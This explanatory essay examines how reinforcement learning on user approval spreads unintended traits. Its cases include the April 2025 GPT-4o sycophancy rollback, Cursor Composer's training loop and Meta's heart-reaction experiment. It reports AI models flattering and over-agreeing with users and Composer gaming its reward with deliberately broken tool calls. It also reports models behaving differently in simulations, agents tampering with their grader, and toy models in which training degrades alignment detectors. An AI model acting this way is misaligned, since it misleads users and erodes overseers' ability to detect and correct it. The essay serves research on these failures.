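Users might prefer flattering answers because they like the flattery, or because those answers happen to be clearer and the flattery itself has no effect on approval. Flattery has the same covariance with approval in both cases, so it spreads equally fast. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call the spread or decline of traits that the reward doesn't explicitly target "trait hitchhiking". They compare it with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

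Soubki and colleagues first built an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some answers had a trait that was either more or less common among good answers. They trained the model with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The trait became more frequent when it was more common among good answers and less frequent when it was less common, although the reward rule was the same in every case.

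The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in one set of runs, which had no suggestions, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Afterwards, they gave each model 512 new questions with wrong suggestions. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option. A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and 1 means the model always copied it.

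Sycophancy ended near zero when suggestions had been absent or right at most 25% of the time. When they had been right at least half the time, five of the nine runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. This is probably because copying a suggestion that is right 90% of the time earns most of the reward without any arithmetic, while copying one that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing among four options.

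No audience was judging these answers. A reward for correctness alone can still make a model more sycophantic, because users are often right and agreeing with them often produces the correct answer. Replacing users' ratings with checkable answers therefore doesn't guarantee that flattery or deference will stop spreading.

Chance also affected the outcome, since runs with equally reliable suggestions ended in opposite ways. In some, the model copied nearly every suggestion, and in others it did not. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics and the influence of a model's starting point on reinforcement learning. Under such dynamics, a small early lead could determine which way of answering the model ends up with.

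Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of another model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Before training, five of the features were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five were unrelated to correctness. Over 20 updates, the features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, with most of the change in the first five updates. The unrelated features stayed close to where they began. The researchers had frozen the layers where they measured the features, so any change had to come from selection.

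The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. In the arithmetic runs, the final estimate of sycophancy was within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged across runs, and for the internal features the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. But the equation is true by definition, so these results mainly show that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. The calculation also needs the updated model, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Correlations measured before training are more useful for prediction, since they generally indicated which way each internal feature would move.

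In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) derive the direction of drift in chat models from a covariance in the starting model, between agreeing with the belief a user expresses and the reward model's score. For small amounts of training, this reduces to a gap between two averages, which a developer could in principle measure before training begins.

### What Trait Selection Decomposition adds

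The Price equation gives the size of a change but not the reasons for it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This lets researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework across several reinforcement learning setups. Knowing which pressure is responsible should help developers remove the cause of an unwanted trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

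A reward-seeking system chooses actions because it expects the grader to reward them, whatever users or developers want. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour reward-seeking, since it is a strategy that works in many settings.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, explains the reasoning with a toy model that sorts a model's attempts at a task into reward-seeking ones and others. In simplified form, the share *p* of reward-seeking attempts grows in proportion to

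p × (1 − p) × (average reward when reward-seeking − average reward otherwise)

The flattery calculation applies here too, except that the gap between the two approaches changes as the model gets better at both. A trick that works in only one setting improves mainly with practice in that setting, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can improve with practice in any setting. If the habit transfers between settings at least as well as the tricks do, and gives an advantage on average, then with enough settings it eventually becomes the main approach, even if the model rarely uses it at first.

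The essay warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. A commenter objected that it leaves out the extra work reward-seeking requires, and that training may simply improve the local skill if working out what the grader wants is useful only to a model that already has that skill. The objection probably applies less to flattery, because a compliment takes only a few words and can be added to a recipe as easily as to a code review.

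### Why the reference version matters

Training with the usual penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference version. The best possible result has a simple form. For each answer,

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. To see why, call the version with these probabilities the target. The divergence is the average, over the new version's answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by reference probability. Substituting the formula for the target turns the quantity that training maximises into

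β × log Z − β × (divergence from the target)

The first part doesn't depend on the new version. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when two versions give every answer the same probability, so the maximum is where the new version matches the target.

Suppose the reward model scores every flattering answer at 0.62 and every other answer at 0.58, and β is 0.6. The target multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.04/0.6), which is again about 1.069. Starting from 10%, the best share is 10.6%. If the developer keeps the original version as the reference, the best share is still 10.6% after 33 rounds or 1,000, because every round has the same target.

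If the developer instead makes the latest checkpoint the reference at the start of each round, the shifts multiply. After k rounds,

new probability is proportional to original probability × exp(k × reward/β)

Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.069, so after k rounds they have grown by a factor of 1.069^k, and its probability passes one half after about 33 rounds. A single round would give the same result if the penalty strength were divided by 33, from 0.6 to about 0.018, so the whole series is nearly unrestrained even though each round can look cautious.

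A fixed reference limits drift but doesn't necessarily keep it small. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.6, the most extreme reward, which gives 1 to all flattery and 0 to everything else, could raise flattery from 10% to 37%. A smaller β would allow a larger increase. When a developer retrains the reward model on new feedback, the target moves too, but the limit stays the same if the range of scores, β and the reference don't change.

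The penalty also limits how far a model moves overall, not how much any particular trait changes, so a model can stay fairly close to its reference and still pick up a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how hidden traits pass into a model through the scores of another model acting as judge. With a reward tied to a fixed reference, the trained model moved about a sixth as far as with an ordinary summed reward. Transfer of the trait was still 0.043, compared with 0.089 under the summed reward, and it went in the judge's direction in all eight pairs of runs.

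Keeping an old reference holds back improvements that users want as well as flattery they'd be better off without, so a company that wants its product to keep learning has a reason to reset it. One compromise would be to train each round against the latest checkpoint but test the result against the original.

Past experience can also slow drift. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, and keeps count of how often its environment has rewarded each. With enough experience, its choices come to match those frequencies. If later training rewards only the task, the agent gradually unlearns the rule, but this takes longer in proportion to how much it had already learned. In a simple case, an agent whose last 1,000 lessons all favoured the rule needs about 1,000 lessons favouring the task before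 it is equally likely to choose either, while an agent that remembers only its latest 50 lessons needs about 25.

Older central bankers revise their inflation forecasts more slowly for the same reason. Brennan and colleagues point out that the protection is partial, because an agent can start breaking a rule occasionally well before it breaks it most of the time. A language model may also forget more easily than their calculation implies, because their agent counts its lessons explicitly and a language model doesn't.

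### Random changes that slip past the checks

In all the examples so far, a reward gives the drift its direction. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal considered whether drift could do harm without such a reward. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. They suggest this would happen even if developers kept selecting for systems that looked aligned, as long as the checks were unreliable and stayed the same.

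The argument compares alignment to heat. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement, so random motion tends to undo it. An aligned model may be an unusual arrangement too, in which case random changes to its weights or memory would tend to make it less aligned. Checks can keep a model aligned, but perhaps only for a limited time, just as a burner keeps the pot warm until the gas runs out. When developers train a model hard against a fixed reward model, the trained model eventually learns to exploit its flaws, for example by using particular words that score well whatever the context. Drift might similarly lead a model to exploit flaws in a fixed set of alignment checks.

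Clymer and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own argument. Only hidden misalignment survives the checks, but a model that is misaligned and hides it well is also unusual. Random changes should then move a model out of hidden misalignment as readily as into it. Their argument therefore works only if there are many more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. This claim is known as the counting argument, and they knew of no experiment that had tested it in this form.

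One of two toy models used to explore the hypothesis follows 10,000 agents that all start aligned but differ in how likely they are to drift and how easy their misalignment is to detect. At each step, some agents drift, and checks remove those they catch. The aligned share falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it drops about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The decline slows because the checks tend to remove agents that drift quickly, which leaves a population that drifts less. If few of the original agents are slow to drift, much more misalignment builds up before the decline slows.

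The other toy model represents training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a little at a time. It has four adjustable numbers: the model's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noisiness of a detector that measures its alignment. Training rewards capability and a good reading from the detector, and occasionally pushes the model towards misalignment. A model that is 80% aligned gets a reading of 90% if the detector's bias adds 10 points. Whenever the detector registers a problem, training improves the reading partly by making the model more aligned and partly by making the detector less accurate. Over time the detector overstates alignment more and misses more problems. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer collapsed. Such a penalty could exist in a real model if the detector relied on internal representations that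 the model also needed for its work.

The experiment with real models was inconclusive. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini and gave them email scenarios in which honesty or obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one, a model had to help its developer argue against a law requiring off-switches for AI, and could give either an accurate assessment or a misleading one that protected its own freedom. Llama-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Neither result fits the hypothesis, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

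The researchers came to think the hypothesis was probably false for the language models of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, reasoned in mostly benign ways although its developer hadn't trained it to be harmless or honest. The misalignment they had seen in other models mostly resembled characters from the training text or behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than goals acquired by chance. They still thought it too early to rule out the hypothesis for more powerful systems, and called for more experiments.

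### Random and directed drift

Random steps partly cancel, but steps in one direction add up, so over long periods even a slight consistent preference will outweigh much larger random variation. If flattery's share moved by 0.6 percentage points each round in a random direction, it would typically be about 3.4 points from its starting value after 33 rounds, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. With the steady approval gap, it rises by 40 points over the same 33 rounds.

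Repeating the training from the same starting point would help to distinguish random drift, which should scatter the runs in different directions, from directed drift, which should move most of them the same way. Results can show both. In the arithmetic experiment, reliable suggestions made copying more likely, but chance affected which runs ended up copying.

The difference is less sharp once developers start removing models that fail a test. In the population of 10,000 agents, changes happen at random, but the checks determine which agents remain. The Price equation implies that any trait correlated with passing the checks should become more common, including being hard to detect and drifting slowly. If drifting slowly is more strongly linked to survival than being hard to detect, the checks mostly preserve alignment; if not, they mostly hide its loss.

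More recent behaviour looks more like directed drift. In summer 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Brennan and colleagues, an independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. A history of rewards gives agents a reason to focus on a grader that random change does not, but these observations don't establish how the agents came to behave this way.

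Directed drift at least has a cause that developers can try to remove. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

If the penalty weight λ is high enough, flattering answers no longer receive more reward than others, and flattery stops spreading. But the penalty applies only to what the trait score measures. If the score counts obvious compliments but not the habit of agreeing too readily, users' approval can keep making the model more agreeable while its measured flattery falls.

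## The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025, none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so a new version of GPT-4o could flatter users much more than the old one without scoring worse on any test. OpenAI began rolling out such a version on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* called the changes to the model's manner subtle and described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

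Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One of them proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal as a joke, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode.

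By Sunday OpenAI had decided the new version wasn't acceptable. It edited the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI normally tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. For the April update, engineers built many candidate models, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which compares how different users react to different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which the company called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

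Approval could therefore affect the model twice, first as a reward during training and then as a way of choosing between finished candidates. OpenAI had already used approval in the second way in August 2024, when it justified a GPT-4o update in its release notes by saying that users tended to prefer the new version. It admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed.

### A reward built on thumbs

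OpenAI first attributed the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, published on 2 May, lists several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI says that together they weakened the main reward signal.

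A small calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the thumbs reward scores a sycophantic answer 0.15 higher than a plain one, while the main reward scores it 0.10 lower. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total reward,

advantage of the sycophantic answer = 0.15 × w − 0.10 × (1 − w)

The advantage is negative as long as *w* is below 40%. Suppose *w* starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points. Either change alone brings *w* to 35%, so training still discourages sycophancy, but both together bring it to 50%, so training encourages it. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and memory and fresher data would have acted less directly than a reward weight, but the net effect of opposing rewards can reverse suddenly.

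Thumbs also differ from the comparisons that reward models usually learn from, because each thumb rates one answer instead of comparing two answers to the same request. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. Without a comparison, such a model can score an answer highly because the user was already happy rather than because the answer was good. Lambert thinks people click thumbs down out of frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs up, and he isn't surprised that those clicks favour answers designed to keep people engaged. He suspects that the reward model was too easy to exploit, since training with several rewards tends to increase whichever is easiest to increase.

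Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. In its own account, OpenAI blames several changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither account describes a version trained with everything except the thumbs reward, which would be needed to measure how much the thumbs contributed. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs was. In its first account, OpenAI describes them as an established part of training, so perhaps it had used them less directly before.

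Lambert says a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at the leading companies tell him they don't think about keeping users hooked. But by then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team. Managers could therefore have favoured engagement when choosing between models, even if the engineers weren't aiming for it. OpenAI already had written rules against sycophancy in its models, so the flattery probably wasn't an intended change, even though managers knowingly released the update despite a warning.

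### Do people reward agreement?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring agreeable answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users prefer them.

They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In a set of harmful actions, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47%. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often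 than humans", seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human baseline for the Reddit posts is zero.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how users react to sycophancy. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. The first also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

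| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer | Would use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The sycophantic answers made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, yet people still rated those answers as better. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human was giving the advice changed the effect on their judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and someone who mistakes agreement for impartiality will probably click thumbs up in good faith.

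The quality ratings matter most for training. But the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, which probably differ more than two typical attempts at the same answer. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, since readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments also covered only personal conflicts, and participants rated the advice right after getting it, before they could find out how well it worked. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, so the study supports the first half of OpenAI's explanation, that people like agreement, but can't show how much their approval changed GPT-4o.

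### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI tested each candidate offline with fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The candidate called HH generally did well, but OpenAI later concluded that these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide and health, categories that don't include a sincere person with a bad business plan.

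The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The new reward had trained the model to produce much the same reactions, so we should expect a flattering model to do well. The test was a poor check on the training because both relied too heavily on users' reactions.

Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", and some of these testers reported that HH "felt" slightly off. In OpenAI's account, the warning was vague. Sycophancy wasn't on the testers' list, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.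 If their report is right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault before the release.

The few people who were uneasy about the update had no measurement to support their view. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none had yet become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's managers chose to trust the good scores over these people's unease, which the company now calls the wrong decision. Lambert estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release like this one, and people can easily assume that so many measurements cover everything important.

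The public objected within a day to a model that trial users had liked. One difference is that the trial users were reacting to answers about their own lives and ideas, whereas after the release people could also read the answers that others were posting. Being told that your idea is brilliant is less pleasant once you learn that ChatGPT also saw potential in a soggy cereal cafe. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

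### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its written rules
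- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first account had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither promised to stop using thumbs as a reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, shows the clearest sign of progress. OpenAI scored the new model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, much like the penalty on unwanted traits that Soubki and colleagues suggest. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Because OpenAI had trained the model on such scores, the results from real conversations are more convincing. In early tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, though these are OpenAI's own preliminary measurements. Approval continued to shape the product,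 because the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers each request keeps learning from users' preferences, among other signals.

In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, without waiting for a public outcry. It did so less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That October it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it reports that answers in sensitive conversations fell short of its standards 65–80% less often. It seems to have kept its promise about known limitations less consistently. The release notes list some for a voice update in June 2025, but several 2026 notes about changes of tone mention only improvements.

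Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT's users can now choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Even if a developer removes flattery from the training reward, users' approval can still influence how the model behaves through decisions about what to sell.

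Sycophancy remained a concern in autumn 2026. The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that October that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing too readily with users. Steady pressure to win approval would explain that increase, but so might rewards for correct answers, which can also teach a model to defer to users.

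### A jump, with perhaps a smaller step before it

The April update is good evidence that approval data can change how a deployed model behaves. OpenAI identified user feedback as a likely cause, and Cheng and colleagues independently found in experiments that people reward agreement. The size of the change is much less certain, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives sycophancy scores for the model before and after the update.

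GPT-4o became more flattering in a single update, so the episode isn't evidence of slow drift. It doesn't show whether anyone would have objected if the same increase had been spread over 30 updates.

An earlier update may also have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though by less. On the Sunday after the April release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic, as BGR reported at the time. Those updates included the March version, which OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during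 conversations with ChatGPT, and HH can't explain them all because it was in use for only a few days.

A milder form of sycophancy may have survived because it was milder and came with improvements OpenAI wanted to keep. But two updates are too few to establish a trend, and Altman's remark isn't a measurement. OpenAI's published sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o covers only the version in use in August 2025. Scores on the same conversations for every version since May 2024 would show whether sycophancy had been rising gradually before it jumped.

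## Products that learn from live users: Cursor, Meta and chatbot memory

Cursor can release several new versions of its coding agent, Composer, in a day, so small changes driven by approval should add up faster in Composer than in a model like GPT-4o.

### From a user's reaction to a new checkpoint

Cursor first used live feedback to train Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, and the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts,

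expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The improvement came mostly from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected.

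Composer does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
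4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and reactions to it supply the data for the next cycle.

The speed matters because this kind of training works best on reactions to the version it is adjusting. Reactions to an older version can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

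In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an answer. He says live training can only refine a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but a live user sees only one attempt. A happy user may just have had an easy task. OpenAI's thumbs ratings had the same weakness, and Cursor needs large batches of data to average out this noise. Cassano wouldn't describe the rewards used for Composer 2, so outsiders can't check exactly what Cursor counts as a sign that a user is happy.

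In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Shorter waits could explain part of the fall in dissatisfied messages. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of cycles behind these gains.

### Two faults that escaped the penalty

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer then began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided any negative reward.

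When the model tried a hard task and failed, training made that attempt less likely and the alternatives more likely. One alternative was a broken call, which training never made less likely because Cursor threw those examples away. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second fault was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so asking the user a clarifying question was safer than attempting a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so some increase in questions was welcome. In the simplified Tab example, withholding a suggestion stops being the better choice once the chance of acceptance passes 25%. A quirk in Composer's reward function meant that its incentive to avoid editing never reversed in this way, and its editing rate kept falling.

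Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. It then changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would otherwise fall "precipitously", which suggests a steep decline. But when a company releases several checkpoints a day, many small updates can add up to a steep decline in a short time.

This is a documented but narrow case of gradual, unintended change in a product that learns from its users. Composer's tendency to ask questions rather than make edits extended across many coding tasks, but nobody has shown that it affected Composer's behavior outside coding.

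Composer was avoiding disapproval, so this could happen even if users didn't like its questions. The reward reflected only some of its mistakes. Pennsylvania's trial judges faced a similar imbalance, since voters rarely heard about sentences that were too long. In both cases, behaviour moved towards the mistake that was less likely to be punished.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get work done will object, which helps developers find the flaw.

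There is some truth to this, at least for code. A programmer can run a program and see whether it works, and Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cassano also says models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there to get a better reward. Live training removes that incentive, because a trick that exploits a flaw in the simulation doesn't work with a real customer.

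But Cursor says its own monitoring caught the fall in editing. Users who were asked one unnecessary question couldn't have known that the editing rate was falling for everyone. Cursor's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is hard to achieve. Users will report cheating that annoys them, but GPT-4o's users rewarded flattery they enjoyed. Users may also miss harm that appears late or affects someone else. An edit with a security flaw that nobody finds for a year stays in the codebase and counts as a success.

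The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe are meant to catch a decline in coding quality. Their post reports no tests of values, such as whether Composer has become less honest about its mistakes or more willing to help with harmful software. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said existing benchmarks don't capture communication style and effort calibration well, although both matter to users. Users' reactions could easily change both traits.

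Composer has other restraints. Most of its training doesn't involve live users. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 learned from 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, with rewards for success, brevity and elegance. Cursor also built both versions on the same open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If each major version starts from that model, drift in one version can reach the next only through the training data, such as data collected from the earlier version's users.

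That route may have become more important. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the coding tool has since become Grok Build. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data on real interactions between developers and agents. Grok 4.5 learned from those users in one large batch, and it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues for the Grok models.

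Jackson and colleagues expected users to respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, but to judge a finished job rather than a single edit. This should make the feedback more informative and slow the accumulation of small errors. The team was also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each version would have its own audience and could drift in ways that tests of the general model would miss.

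### Meta's experiment with "love" reactions

Meta trained its chatbot, Meta AI, with and without a reward for users' approval, a comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o. Users can press and hold one of the chatbot's messages to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to win more of these "love" reactions.

Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. A user whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, so people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to send hearts and to return.

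Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. A penalty kept each version close to the starting model. They tested the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

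| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts, not from the live test. Because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment gives much better evidence of cause than the GPT-4o episode. The 28% gain is statistically solid, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%. The moderate version's gain could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

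The answers changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

The spread of the word "bye" is a clear case of trait hitchhiking. People often send a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Training then made farewells more common, including where they made no sense. In one case, the model answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. For every 100,000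 messages, it earned about 28 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" in about 2,100 more messages. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The aggressive version's helpfulness score was 16% lower than the baseline's, but percentages of such scores are hard to interpret. Under the standard formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 means raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe loss.

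Safety is more worrying in the long run. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The rate of safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point. This is a small, measured example of the drift in the thought experiment where users gradually wear down a coding assistant's refusals.

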